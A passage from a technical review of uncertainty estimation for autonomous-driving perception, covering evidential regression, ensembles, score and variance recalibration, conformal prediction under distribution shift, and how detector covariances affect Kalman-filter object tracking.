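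$$\mathbb E[(p-y)^2]=(m-y)^2+v$$

This is always lowest when $v$ is zero, so the loss favors unlimited evidence, even after ten training examples. A loss that scores only the mean doesn't depend on $v$, so any amount of evidence does equally well. Developers therefore add a penalty that lowers the evidence. The estimated uncertainty then depends on the penalty's weight, which they could change without collecting any new data.

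*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2023) identifies a related problem with regression. For a given $\alpha$, the likelihood depends on $\beta$ and $\nu$ only through the combination $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$. With $\alpha=2$, for example, $\beta=1$ and $\nu=1$ give the same predicted distribution as $\beta=1.8$ and $\nu=9$. The first pair splits the variance into 1 aleatoric and 1 epistemic, and the second into 1.8 and 0.2, but the training data cannot determine which split is right.

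In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Juergens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) tested evidential uncertainty estimates against how much a network's predictions would vary if it were retrained on fresh datasets of the same size. Evidential methods did not generally reproduce that variation, and the researchers concluded that the estimates have only a relative meaning.

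Defenders can reply that a relative score is often enough, because an alarm only has to rank the tricycle above ordinary cars, and engineers can set its threshold on held-out data. Shen and colleagues (2024) partly support this, since they found that evidential methods behave more like detectors of unfamiliar input than like measures of model uncertainty. Meinert and colleagues also proposed other definitions of the two uncertainties. But a planner that uses a variance in square metres to set how much room to leave needs more than a ranking, and for that use the objections seem decisive to me.

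Good uncertainty rankings do not require evidential training either. In *Increasing Trustworthiness of Edge AI by Adding Uncertainty Estimation to Object Detection*, Hofstätter (2025) trained versions of YOLO11n, a small camera detector, on Cityscapes and tested them on four other sets of driving images, two with simulated fog or rain. The table gives the average chance that a random wrong detection had higher uncertainty than a random correct one.

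| Method | Wrong ranked above correct | Frames per second, data-centre GPU | Frames per second, CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary class scores | 90.1% | 715 | 21.0 |
| Evidential head | 89.7% | 718 | 19.0 |
| Three heads, shared network | 82.7% | 518 | 16.2 |
| Dropout, 15 runs | 82.4% | 213 | 6.8 |

The unmodified detector ranked its errors best. Hofstätter froze all the shared layers and trained only the heads, so this result does not test full ensembles. The ranking also leaves out missed objects, which were the majority, since the unmodified detector's average recall was about 26%.

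### Why ensembles help with pixels and struggle with boxes

In segmentation, ensembles usually do better than dropout, and Bhandary K and colleagues found this on almost every measure. On SemanticKITTI, a labelled lidar dataset, average IoU was 44.9% for one network, 47.0% with 10% dropout and 48.5% for an ensemble of ten networks. Most gains levelled off at eight to ten networks. The improvement was uneven, as IoU rose from 34% to 42% for people but fell from 17% to 15% for trucks.

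Ensembles also helped in Landgraf and colleagues' fog tests, though not always. In the thickest fog, calibration error was 4.5% for an ensemble of ten networks and 7.8% for a single network, but in moderate fog the ensemble was slightly worse (5.6% against 5.4%). The ensemble still failed to flag 36% of the wrong pixels in the thickest fog.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) provides a third comparison. It predicts how well a driving model will drive by weighting the model's errors on recorded data by the model's uncertainty. Estimating that uncertainty with an ensemble instead of dropout raised the metric's correlation with actual driving scores from 0.69 to 0.80.

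Results for object detection are much less favourable. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, adding dropout to a detector with a variance head lowered its mAP by one percentage point and did not improve its box variances. An ensemble of five networks raised mAP slightly, but its uncertainty estimates were about as good as those of one network. Feng and colleagues concluded that neither method justified the extra computation.

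They suggest that 70,000 training images left little epistemic uncertainty, which could explain the results on familiar images. On the Lyft recordings, the ensemble's benefit may instead have been small because the box scores left out most of the failures.

Beemelmanns and colleagues got worse results on nuScenes, a large urban driving dataset, when they used an ensemble of six networks or six dropout runs. For their camera detector, the calibration error of the class scores rose from 8.6% to 9.1% with the ensemble and to 9.5% with dropout. The detector's mAP fell from 38.3% to 33.2% with the ensemble and to 36.9% with dropout.

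The likely cause is that software must work out which detectors' boxes refer to the same object before it can average them. Segmentation networks all label the same pixels or lidar points, so software can average their outputs directly. Beemelmanns and colleagues grouped nearby boxes of the same class and averaged each group, which often merged neighbouring objects in crowded scenes. If six networks all correctly locate two traffic cones half a metre apart, merging the boxes produces one cone in the gap with a position spread of 25 centimetres, even though the networks agree.

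The ensemble's mAP ranged from 23% to 33%, depending on how the researchers measured distance between boxes and where they set the limit for grouping them. Under one grouping rule, doubling the ensemble to 12 networks lowered mAP from 27.5% to 23.5%. The method also deleted any box that wasn't grouped with a box from another run. If only one of six networks detects a pedestrian, the networks disagree strongly about something important, but the method removes the pedestrian from the output.

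Earlier work with the same kind of clustering used KITTI, which has three classes and less crowded scenes. Outputs are also easier to combine when detectors use a fixed grid of candidate boxes, because each candidate covers the same place in every network and the software can average candidates before removing duplicates. Separately trained query-based detectors share no such grid.

A second problem was that Beemelmanns and colleagues calculated the box variances only from the spread between runs, which leaves out any noise that all the runs estimate in the same way. The resulting position intervals missed their nominal coverage by 29 percentage points for the ensemble and 36 for dropout, compared with 4.4 for a variance head. Feng and colleagues found a similar failure in their dropout detector, which had a box loss of 2,807 without a variance head and 15.4 with one. These results are strong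 evidence against using the spread between runs alone as a box variance, but weaker evidence against ensembles that match their members' boxes correctly and have each member predict a variance.

### Running them in a car

These methods slow detection, so a car travels farther between processed frames. On a desktop graphics card, Feng and colleagues' detector ran at 22 frames per second without uncertainty and 2.6 with a variance head and ten dropout runs. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 0.6 metres between frames at the first rate and 5.3 metres at the second. The ensemble ran at 6.1 frames per second if the software merged boxes before removing duplicates, and 3.4 if it merged them afterwards. Running the networks on separate processors would reduce the delay, but not the energy or memory they need.

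Timings on hardware meant for vehicles are rarer. *UfM* (2026) measured the time, energy and memory used for depth estimation on Nvidia's Orin AGX, an embedded computer for robots and vehicles. With ten networks, estimating uncertainty accounted for about 90% of each, as expected when nine of the ten are there only for that purpose.

The method it proposes spreads the ensemble over a video by running one network per frame and combining the result with other networks' predictions for the same points in earlier frames. This took 24 milliseconds per image in total. The tests used indoor scenes, where most surfaces stay still. On a street, pedestrians move between frames, and the method could wrongly count that movement as disagreement between the networks.

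## Recalibration and conformal prediction

A detector's scores and variances are often wrong in a consistent direction, so engineers can correct them without retraining the network. They run the network on a calibration set, which is labelled data it was not trained on, then compare its predicted uncertainty with its actual errors and fit a correction. Conformal prediction uses the same kind of data to build regions that are guaranteed to contain the true value at a specified rate. Both methods assume that driving conditions will resemble those in the calibration set.

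### Correcting the scores

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides every logit $z$ by one number $T$. Platt scaling uses two numbers, one that stretches the logits and one that shifts them. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) gives the corrected scores as

$$\text{temperature: }\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}},\qquad \text{Platt: }\frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

Engineers choose $T$, or $a$ and $b$, so that the corrected scores give the outcomes in the calibration set the highest likelihood.

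Temperature scaling moves all scores towards 0.5 or all scores away from it. With $T=2$, for example, a score of 0.9 falls to 0.75, while a score of 0.5 doesn't change. Suppose that 75% of a detector's boxes scored 0.9 are correct, but only 20% of those scored 0.4. No temperature lowers both scores, but Platt scaling with $a=0.95$ and $b=-1$ lowers them to about 0.75 and 0.20.

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises, instead of a fixed formula. If boxes scored 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 are correct 40%, 55% and 50% of the time, the last two are out of order, so the method merges them and, if the two groups are equally large, gives both 52.5%. It can correct any distortion that keeps the scores in order, but *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) warns that it overfits more easily. For a lidar detector with ten classes, Beemelmanns and colleagues needed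 10 parameters for a separate temperature per class, 20 for Platt scaling and 1,364 for isotonic regression.

Küppers and colleagues also corrected the score using the box's position and size, since calibration was worse near the edges of the image. Sorting boxes into bins worked best when the score was the only input. With all five inputs, just three bins per input made 243 cells to fill, and smooth formulas did better.

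*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) notes that temperature scaling and isotonic regression never change which class an image classifier picks. In a driving system, recalibration can still change which boxes reach the planner, because detectors discard boxes below a fixed score. After the Platt correction above, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.35. If engineers kept a cut-off of 0.35, the detector would discard every box that used to score between 0.35 and 0.6, including some around real pedestrians.

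### Correcting afterwards or during training

Some researchers instead add a calibration term to the training loss so that the network learns better scores. For detectors, the evidence favours correcting scores after training. *Correctness Metric Matters* reports that in Kuzucu and colleagues' 2024 comparison, isotonic regression had a calibration error (D-ECE) more than 7 percentage points lower than Cal-DETR, a training-time method, on everyday photographs.

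Beemelmanns and colleagues found the same on driving data. Their uncorrected camera detector had a D-ECE of 8.6%. Two training-time methods, Cal-DETR and TCD, raised this to 9.3% and 9.6%, while isotonic regression fitted separately for each class cut it to 3.0%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the training-time methods, which were designed for 2D boxes. TCD relies on the overlap between predicted and true boxes, which in 3D may be zero for small objects.

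*Correctness Metric Matters* offers the reasonable criterion that changing the training is worthwhile only if it fixes something rescaling cannot, such as a wrong rule for which training boxes count as correct.

### Rescaling the variances

Predicted variances can be corrected in a similar way. Beemelmanns and colleagues divided each one by a constant, chosen so that intervals of every size came as close as possible to their nominal coverage on the calibration set. With separate constants for each class, the average coverage error for box centres fell from 4.4 to 1.7 percentage points. With one set of constants for all classes, it fell only to 4.0, and the error for box sizes rose from 4.6 to 5.1. A shared constant scales the variances of every class in the same direction, so it cannot correct a detector whose variances are, for example, too small for cars and too large for traffic cones.

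Multiplying all the variances by a constant also preserves their ratios. This can make the variances right on average, but if the network gives an unfamiliar vehicle, such as a motorised tricycle, the same variance as an ordinary car, the two will still be equal after rescaling.

### Adding feature density

Beemelmanns and colleagues designed *Query2Uncertainty* to make the correction depend on how familiar each object is. Each query in their detectors is a vector of 256 numbers. They collected the queries that had matched real objects in the training data and fitted a density model to those of each class. For a new query, the software combines these densities as DDU does, takes the logarithm, and converts it to $d$, the number of standard deviations above or below the calibration set's average.

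For temperature scaling, each query then gets its own temperature:

$$T(d)=T\,\big[1+\gamma\tanh(s\,d)\big]$$

The method fits $T$ and the sensitivity $s$ to the calibration data, while $\gamma$ limits the adjustment. With the paper's value of $\gamma=0.2$ and a base temperature of 1.5, the adjusted temperature stays between 1.2 and 1.8. A raw score of 0.9 therefore becomes a score between 0.77 and 0.86, however unusual the object is. The method scales the variances by a similarly bounded factor. For isotonic regression, it adds a multiple of $d$ to the score and fits the step function to the sum.

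The table shows D-ECE averaged over classes and over score cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.60. The corruptions are simulated faults such as snow, fog and darkness. In the city test, the researchers trained and calibrated the detector on nuScenes recordings from Boston and tested it on recordings from Singapore.

| Detector and conditions | Uncorrected | Isotonic, by class | Isotonic with density |
|---|---|---|---|
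| Camera, familiar | 8.6% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Camera, corruptions | 13.0% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Camera, Boston to Singapore | 10.1% | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| Lidar, familiar | 15.5% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Lidar, corruptions | 22.5% | 7.1% | 6.9% |

Beemelmanns and colleagues write that under corruption the ordinary corrections perform similarly to the uncalibrated model. This is true of the camera corrections shared across classes, the best of which reached an error of 12.0%, but not of the class-wise ones. Class-wise isotonic regression reduced the camera detector's error by 5.6 points both in familiar conditions and under corruption, possibly because much of the miscalibration consists of differences between classes, which persist in bad weather. The remaining error under corruption is still about two and a half times as large as in familiar conditions.

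Density helped little under corruption. Nearly all of its benefit for the camera came in darkness, where it cut the error from 8.4% to 6.5%. Across the other four corruptions, the camera's average error rose from 7.2% to 7.4%, and in fog it rose from 5.9% to 6.9%. Density also raised the lidar detector's error in snow from 7.4% to 9.0%. However, it lowered the camera's location-aware error (LaECE) under every corruption, from 24.3% to 22.2% on average, so it seems to contain some information about badly placed boxes.

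The best evidence for the method's class scores comes from the move to Singapore, but the variances improved much less there. The coverage error for box centres was 10.1 points without correction, 8.6 after rescaling and 8.4 with density. In another test, which simulated spatial misalignment for the lidar detector, using density raised this error from 8.2 points without correction to 8.9. A misaligned sensor may produce queries that look ordinary even though the boxes are in the wrong place.

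### Ranking the errors

Recalibration improves the average fit but offers no guarantee, whereas *split conformal prediction* does. Suppose engineers set aside 99 cases and measure the error in each, meaning the distance between the predicted and true positions. A new case adds a 100th error. If the 100 errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the original 99.

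If that 90th error is 0.8 metres, a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres around the next predicted position will contain the true position with a probability of at least 90%. For $n$ calibration errors and an allowed miss rate of $\delta$, the rank to use is

$$j=\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If $j$ is larger than $n$, there are too few errors to support a finite region. A 90% target needs at least nine and a 99% target at least 99.

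The derivation makes no assumption about the network or the shape of its errors. A bad network gets large circles. The derivation does assume exchangeability, which is harder to satisfy. Exchangeability holds when all cases are independent draws from the same source, but 99 consecutive frames of one pedestrian in clear weather are not exchangeable with a frame of someone else in the rain.

### Boxes and forecast positions

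The prediction region for a box should contain all the box's coordinates at once. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) divides the allowed miss rate among the four coordinates of a 2D box. For 90% coverage of the whole box, each coordinate gets an interval with 97.5% coverage, so the chance that at least one interval misses is at most four times 2.5%, or 10%. A 3D box has seven numbers, so each interval would need about 98.6% coverage.

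The basic method pools all classes, so overly wide intervals for cars can make up for overly narrow ones for pedestrians. Using a separate set of errors for each class prevents this, but the detector may have the class wrong. The paper therefore also builds a set of plausible classes, such as "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and gives the box the widest margin among them. Like most of the scores described earlier, the guarantee doesn't cover objects the detector misses.

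For forecasts, a fixed radius would be wasteful, because a vehicle's position along the road is usually less certain than its position across it. Chugh and Dorn (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, divide each error $e$ by the uncertainty their model predicted in that direction:

$$r=\sqrt{e^\top\Sigma^{-1}e}$$

If the model predicts a standard deviation of 2 metres along the road and 0.5 metres across it, an error of either 3 metres along the road or 0.75 metres across it gives $r=1.5$. The method sorts the calibration values of $r$, takes the value $q$ at the required rank, and multiplies the covariance by $q^2$. The resulting ellipse keeps its predicted shape but changes in size.

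Chugh and Dorn tested this on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, with a model that forecasts five seconds of a vehicle's motion. They calculated a separate $q$ for each time step from 685 scenarios, using the 652nd smallest value for a 95% target. Coverage on the test scenarios was 95.4% when the covariance came from an ensemble and 95.7% when it came from dropout. The ensemble's intervals were about a fifth narrower, which shows why coverage alone is a poor way to choose a model. Before the correction, most of the regions were too wide.

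They also tried rescaling the variances first, and it made almost no difference. If all the variances are four times too large, every $r$ is half of what it should be, $q$ halves too, and the final ellipse is the same.

The calibration and test scenarios came from the same dataset, so the experiment confirms that the method works when its assumption holds but does not test it under distribution shift. The 95% also applies to each time step separately. A vehicle can be inside the ellipse at one second and outside it at four, so the share of whole paths that stay inside may be below 95%. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *When Environments Shift* by recording only the worst scaled error in each scenario, over all time steps and road users. A region that covers the worst error also covers the rest, but it is larger.

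### What the average hides

Conformal coverage is an average over cases, so, like calibration, it can hide poor results for one group. If the prediction regions contain 95% of 900 pedestrians on the pavement but only 45% of 100 stepping off the kerb, overall coverage is still 90%. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that no method can generally guarantee exact coverage for each individual input without further assumptions. Coverage can be guaranteed for specific groups, but somebody has to choose the groups and collect enough cases of each.

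The conformal coverage guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. An unlucky set with few large errors gives regions that are too small for as long as the car uses that calibration. With a 90% target, true coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points with 99 calibration errors, and by about one point with 1,000. In Long and colleagues' tests with 1,000 forecasts, only 55% of calibration sets gave regions with true coverage of at least 90%.

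Using a higher rank fixes this. In the same tests, enlarging the radius from 24.0 to 24.8 metres raised the share of adequate sets to about 89%. But high coverage targets need much more data. Engineers need at least 2,995 calibration cases to be 95% confident that a region covers 99.9% of cases.

### Straight roads and turns

Long and colleagues also tested how coverage changes when the calibration data differ from the test data. They used 49,787 recorded paths from nuScenes and a simple forecaster that assumes each vehicle will keep its current speed and heading for six seconds. When they calibrated on vehicles driving straight and tested on vehicles that turned, coverage fell to 66.9%, against a target of 90%. The 90th-percentile error was 20.2 metres for straight driving and 29.7 metres for turns, so a circle sized for straight driving was too small to cover 90% of turns.

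Mixing turns into the calibration data would still leave coverage on turns below 90%. With all the paths pooled, the radius was 24 metres, which is too small to reach 90% on turns. Coverage would be 90% across all traffic but between 67% and 90% on turns.

Calibrating on Boston and testing on Singapore made almost no difference, as the 90th-percentile errors in the two cities were 23.9 and 23.7 metres. This doesn't show that learned forecasters would transfer as well, because the forecaster here simply extends the current motion in a straight line and has no training data. A network that has learned how people in Boston use junctions could do worse in Singapore.

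A shift can also make regions too large. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), a forecaster calibrated on nuScenes vehicles below 5 metres per second covered 99.8% of faster ones, because fast vehicles tend to follow straighter paths. The paper concludes that coverage never falls short under a change of speed, but it reports results only for the shift from slow to fast vehicles. Regions calibrated on fast, predictable traffic would probably be too small for slow traffic.

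The same paper tested pedestrian forecasts in five places, each time with a model trained on the other four. It calibrated on half of the data from the new place and tested on the other half, and coverage averaged 90.9%. Coverage can therefore hold up in a place the network was not trained on, as long as the calibration errors come from that place. A car that has just entered a new district has no such errors to calibrate on yet.

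### Weighted, adaptive and robust versions

*Weighted* conformal prediction makes the calibration set resemble the new conditions by counting some cases more than others. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives the weight of a case with input $x$ as

$$w(x)=\frac{\text{density of } x \text{ in the new conditions}}{\text{density of } x \text{ in the calibration data}}$$

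If turns make up 10% of the calibration data and 50% of the traffic on a new route, each turn gets a weight of 5 and every other case a weight of 0.56. The method then takes the 90th percentile of the weighted errors. This works if only the mix of inputs has changed. If drivers in the new city approach a junction the same way but then yield less often, the old errors don't apply to them, however they are weighted. Weighting also can't help if the calibration set contains no turns, as in Long and colleagues' test.

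A variant of conformal prediction for slowly drifting conditions gives more weight to recent errors. It avoids estimating densities but assumes that the next few seconds will resemble the recent past. That assumption fails when a car drives out of a tunnel into snow.

*Adaptive* versions widen the region after a miss and narrow it after a success, without needing an estimate of the shift. But Rahaman and colleagues point out that these methods guarantee coverage only on average over time. A system could cover 90 parked cars, miss 10 pedestrians in a row and still meet a 90% target. Feedback also arrives late, as it does for any monitor that relies on past forecast errors.

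*Robust* versions add a margin for a shift of limited size. If no error can grow by more than 8 metres, adding 8 metres to the radius restores the guarantee. A more flexible form also allows a small share of the errors, say 5%, to change by any amount, and compensates by aiming for 95% coverage on the calibration data instead of 90%. On the turning vehicles, Long and colleagues' robust versions brought coverage back to between 90.5% and 96.9%, but the radius grew from 20 metres to between 30 and 37 metres, which is wider than most roads.

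These methods take the size of the shift as an input, and the turning test shows how easy it is to get wrong. One version assumed a limit of 8 metres, although the 90th-percentile error alone had grown by 9.5 metres. It still reached 91.8% coverage because it had separately added almost 3 metres to allow for an unlucky calibration set. More calibration data would have shrunk that margin, and coverage could have fallen below the target.

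Rahaman and colleagues try to keep the margin small by measuring a feature of the current conditions, such as traffic density, and generating synthetic forecast errors to match. A robust margin then has to cover only the difference between the synthetic errors and the real ones. They estimate that difference from a few recordings made in the same conditions or, if there are none, from recordings made in the most similar conditions available. In a simulator with two moving obstacles, the regions with this margin met their 90% target in all ten test environments, including five that were not in the generator's training data.

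Those environments differed mainly in where the obstacles were heading, and the software captured most of that difference by measuring their sideways speed. On a real street, the software would also have to measure a quantity that reflects what has changed. If it tracks traffic density but the change is that children are leaving a school, the synthetic errors will match the wrong conditions.

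## Carrying detection uncertainty into object tracks

A detection shows where a pedestrian is in one frame. To estimate how fast she is walking, or where she is while a van hides her, the software must link detections from successive frames into a track. Many trackers do this with a Kalman filter, which needs a covariance for each new detection as well as for its own prediction. Engineers have traditionally set the detection covariance by hand. A detector with a variance head can supply a different covariance for each box, but this helps only if the predicted variances are realistic.

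### One cycle of a Kalman tracker

For each object, the filter stores an estimate $x$ of position and velocity, with a covariance $P$. When a new frame arrives, it first predicts where the object should be:

$$\hat x=Ax,\qquad \hat P=APA^\top+Q$$

The matrix $A$ moves the position forward by the velocity times the time step. The process noise $Q$ allows for unexpected changes in speed and adds uncertainty at every prediction. This step does not directly use the detector's covariance.

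Next, the tracker associates detections with tracks. It compares each detection $z$ with the predicted position $H\hat x$, where $H$ picks out the quantities that the detector measures, and scales the difference by the combined uncertainty:

$$S=H\hat PH^\top+R,\qquad d^2=(z-H\hat x)^\top S^{-1}(z-H\hat x)$$

Here $R$ is the detector's covariance and $d^2$ is the squared normalised distance. A gate rules out pairs whose $d^2$ is too large. If the errors are Gaussian and the covariances are right, $d^2$ is below 3.84 for 95% of correct pairs when one coordinate is measured, and below 9.21 for 99% of correct pairs when two are measured. An assignment algorithm then chooses among the remaining pairs.

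For each match, the filter updates the track:

$$K=\hat PH^\top S^{-1},\qquad x=\hat x+K(z-H\hat x),\qquad P=(I-KH)\hat P$$

The gain $K$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the detection. A large $R$ gives a small gain.

An unmatched detection starts a new track. In *3D Multi-Object Tracking Based on Uncertainty-Guided Data Association* (He, Fu and Wang, 2023), the new track copies the detection's variances and starts with zero velocity, because a single box does not show motion. Trackers commonly confirm a track after several matches and delete it after several misses, so $R$ affects deletion indirectly, by influencing which detections match the track.

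### How an overconfident detector loses a pedestrian

Suppose the filter predicts a pedestrian's position along one direction with a variance of 1 m², and a correct detection of her is 3 metres from the predicted position. If the detector assigns the detection a variance of 0.25 m², then $d^2=9/1.25=7.2$. This is above the 95% limit of 3.84, so the tracker rejects the detection. If the detector assigns a variance of 4 m², then $d^2=9/5=1.8$ and the tracker accepts it. The gain is 0.2, so the estimate moves 0.6 metres towards the detection and its variance falls to 0.8 m².

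If the detector's real error variance is 4 m² but it always outputs 0.25 m², the gate will reject about a third of correct detections instead of 5%.

After a rejection, the old track continues along its predicted path while the detection starts a second track with no velocity. If process noise adds 1 m² per frame and the detections stay 3 metres from the prediction, $d^2$ falls to 4.0 in the next frame and 2.8 in the one after, so the old track could match again. But by then the new track is much closer to the detections, and they will probably match it instead. The pedestrian then has a shorter history and a new identity number, which evaluators count as an *identity switch*.

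### Tracking from vehicles in 3D

Variances that are too large cause the opposite problem. If a car disappears behind a lorry, its predicted covariance grows with every frame, and its track starts to match almost anything nearby. Suppose the detector's variance is 4 m². A hidden track with a variance of 20 m² that lies 3 metres from a detection has $d^2=0.38$, while a well-observed track with a variance of 1 m² that lies 2 metres away has $d^2=0.8$. Matching by normalised distance would therefore choose the hidden track. Adding $\log S$, as the Gaussian likelihood does, would reverse the choice, because the hidden track would then score 3.6 and the well-observed track 2.4.

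He and colleagues compare the full distributions of the track and the detection, then multiply the matching cost by the track's average variance, so that an uncertain track must fit a detection better to be matched with it. Compared with the normalised distance, this cost reduced identity switches on KITTI from 21 to 14. On nuScenes, it raised AMOTA, an overall accuracy score, from 0.672 to 0.698. However, the covariances come from training-set statistics, so the tracker can represent that a car has been out of sight for a while, but not the detector's uncertainty about a particular box.

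*Uncertainty-Aware AB3DMOT by Variational 3D Object Detection* (Oleksiienko and Iosifidis, 2023) gives a lidar tracker a covariance for each box, estimated by running a randomised detector several times. The main score, MOTA, starts at 100% and subtracts missed objects, false ones and identity switches as a share of all real objects. On KITTI, the randomised detector scored 72.05% with the same fixed covariance for every box, against 68.71% for the original detector. Using the predicted covariances raised this only to 72.13%, and the best of many mixtures of predicted and fixed covariances, all tried on the same dataset, reached 72.30%. Almost all the improvement therefore came from better boxes.

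### Two camera trackers

In 2024, Lee and Waslander reported a larger effect with UncertaintyTrack, a set of additions to existing camera trackers. It uses the predicted covariance as $R$ and discards boxes whose corners are very uncertain. It then enlarges unmatched boxes to the edge of their 95% error regions and tries to match them again, starting with the most certain. On the BDD100K validation set, these additions cut identity switches in the ByteTrack tracker by 19%, from 46,732 to 37,682. Missed objects fell by 6%, but false positives rose by 24%.

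Most of the benefit came from enlarging the boxes. On its own, using the covariance in the Kalman filter cut switches by only 0.6% and slightly lowered MOTA. Adding it to the other three changes, however, increased the reduction in switches from 14.3% to 19.4%. Lee and Waslander suggest that a Gaussian may describe the detector's errors poorly.

On the test set, UncertaintyTrack did much worse than the published version of ByteTrack, with 73,124 switches against 15,466 and an average MOTA of 33.5% against 40.1%. Lee and Waslander point out that the published trackers match detections using learned scores, which their tracker lacks and which can help greatly on BDD100K. They had also removed a step that fills gaps in tracks afterwards, because a car cannot wait for later frames. The 19% improvement is therefore over a reduced version of ByteTrack, and it is unclear how much of it would remain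 in a tracker with learned matching.

The effect of the additions also depends on the detector. When Lee and Waslander switched to *BayesOD*, which was less accurate and predicted wider distributions, ByteTrack's false objects more than tripled and its MOTA fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. A box enlarged by a very wide margin overlaps many things.

*UTrack* (Solano-Carrillo, Sattler and colleagues, 2024) sets $R$ to the spread of the overlapping boxes that non-maximum suppression would merge, so it needs no variance head. The same kind of estimate had a very poor likelihood in Feng and colleagues' detector comparison, but on videos of dancers it raised HOTA, a combined detection and identity score, from 53.8% to 55.8%. Speed fell from about 32 to 27 frames per second. The relative reliability of boxes may be useful to a filter even when the absolute variances are wrong. In very dense crowds the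 unmodified tracker tended to do better, possibly because heavy occlusion makes the measured spread inaccurate.

### CalibTrack: learned against hand-set covariances

The most controlled comparison uses fixed cameras instead of vehicle-mounted ones. *CalibTrack* (Roberts, Iyer and Ayanian, 2026) tracks pedestrians in WildTrack, which has seven cameras around an outdoor area, and MultiviewX, a more crowded simulated scene with six. A small network predicts the covariance of each person's position on the ground from ten features of the detection, including its estimated depth, box size and confidence. The hand-set alternative, from the earlier system ModTrack, increases the variance with depth and when depth estimates disagree. Each comparison kept the detections and tracker settings the same and changed only the covariance.

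The researchers tested three trackers, which handle ambiguous matches differently, on clean images and on six degraded versions with simulated rain, snow, fog, dust, pixel noise or brown discolouration. The table gives IDF1, which measures how consistently tracks keep the right identity.

| Scene and tracker | Clean, hand-set | Clean, learned | Degraded, hand-set | Degraded, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
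| WildTrack, GM-PHD | 95.5% | 89.6% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| WildTrack, δ-GLMB | 86.5% | 81.4% | 65.4% | 67.6% |
| WildTrack, JIPDA | 90.1% | 89.2% | 72.1% | 75.5% |
| MultiviewX, GM-PHD | 86.2% | 83.9% | 56.8% | 56.4% |
| MultiviewX, δ-GLMB | 83.6% | 83.8% | 64.8% | 66.1% |
| MultiviewX, JIPDA | 85.7% | 85.0% | 63.5% | 64.1% |

On WildTrack, the hand-set rule was better on clean images and the learned one on degraded images. With δ-GLMB on degraded WildTrack images, however, learned covariances improved IDF1 but lowered MOTA from 57.6% to 51.5%. On degraded MultiviewX images, multiplying all the hand-set covariances by one constant gave a higher IDF1 than the learned covariances for two of the three trackers. Roberts and colleagues attribute the weak gains on MultiviewX to crowding, since a covariance cannot recover people the detector misses or separate neighbours who look alike to the tracker.

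Each of these test sets contains only 40 frames, or 20 seconds of video. When the researchers tested on every part of WildTrack in turn, the learned covariances still scored an average of 2.6 IDF1 points higher than the hand-set ones on degraded images. On clean images, the two methods' MOTA differed by only 0.4 points, less than the variation between parts.

Better calibration did not guarantee better tracking. Roberts and colleagues measured the average squared error relative to the stated variance, a ratio that should be 1. The hand-set rule tracked best on clean WildTrack images, even though it scored 0.45 there, meaning its variances were about twice as large as they should have been. A gate that is somewhat too wide may do little harm when people are well spaced. The learned covariances scored 1.13 on clean images, 1.58 on degraded ones and 2.26 in simulated rain, so they did not grow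 enough as the errors grew.

That happened even though the covariance network had trained on rain. In a harder test, the researchers left each type of degradation out of the network's training in turn. On WildTrack, the learned covariances still beat the rescaled ones on average, but the hand-set rule had a better MOTA. The detector had trained on every condition, so this test does not show how a complete system would perform in unfamiliar weather.

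### Errors that repeat from frame to frame

A Kalman filter normally assumes that detection errors are independent between frames. Suppose a pedestrian stands still and each detection has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. After 25 detections, a filter without process noise calculates a standard deviation of about 0.1 metres for her position. But if 0.4 metres of the error comes from a constant source, such as a misaligned sensor or a parked van that always hides the same side of her, averaging doesn't remove it. The real error is still about 0.4 metres, four times the calculated value. Process noise narrows the gap, but at 0.01 m² per frame the calculated standard deviation settles at about 0.21 metres, still only about half the real error.

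This does not show up in the filter's residuals, because the track shifts along with the detections. In the example, successive detections differ from the track by only about 0.3 metres, so the detector looks more accurate than its reported uncertainty implies. An adaptive filter that estimates $R$ from these differences would make the overconfidence worse.

Separating out the error that cameras share can keep the combined variance from being underestimated. Roberts and colleagues split each covariance into one part specific to a camera's detection and another for calibration errors common to all cameras, and shrink only the first when they combine views. If seven cameras each have an independent variance of 0.7 m² and share a variance of 0.1 m², the combined variance is 0.2 m². Treating all the error as independent would give 0.11 m². However, the same calibration error recurs in the next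 frame, and the filter still averages it as if it were new. Engineers can prevent this by adding the constant calibration offset to the filter's state as a separate unknown.

Covariance intersection is a more cautious method that allows for any amount of correlation between estimates. When it merges two estimates with equal variances of 0.25 m², the result keeps that variance, whereas the usual formula would halve it. Lee and Waslander use an approximation of covariance intersection to merge overlapping boxes within a frame.

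### Keeping a distribution over classes

Class scores also change from frame to frame. A tracker that stores only the latest label may call a woman with a bicycle a pedestrian, then a cyclist, then a pedestrian again. Alternatively, it can keep a probability for each class and update it with Bayes' rule:

$$p_t(c)\;\propto\;p_{t-1}(c)\,\ell_t(c)$$

Here $\ell_t(c)$ is how likely the new evidence would be if the object belonged to class $c$. If the classes were equally common in training, the detector's class scores can be used as $\ell_t(c)$. Suppose the track's probabilities are 0.9 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "cyclist", and the detector's scores in the next frame are 0.3 and 0.7. The new frame alone would label the object a cyclist, but the combined probability of "pedestrian" is 0.79.

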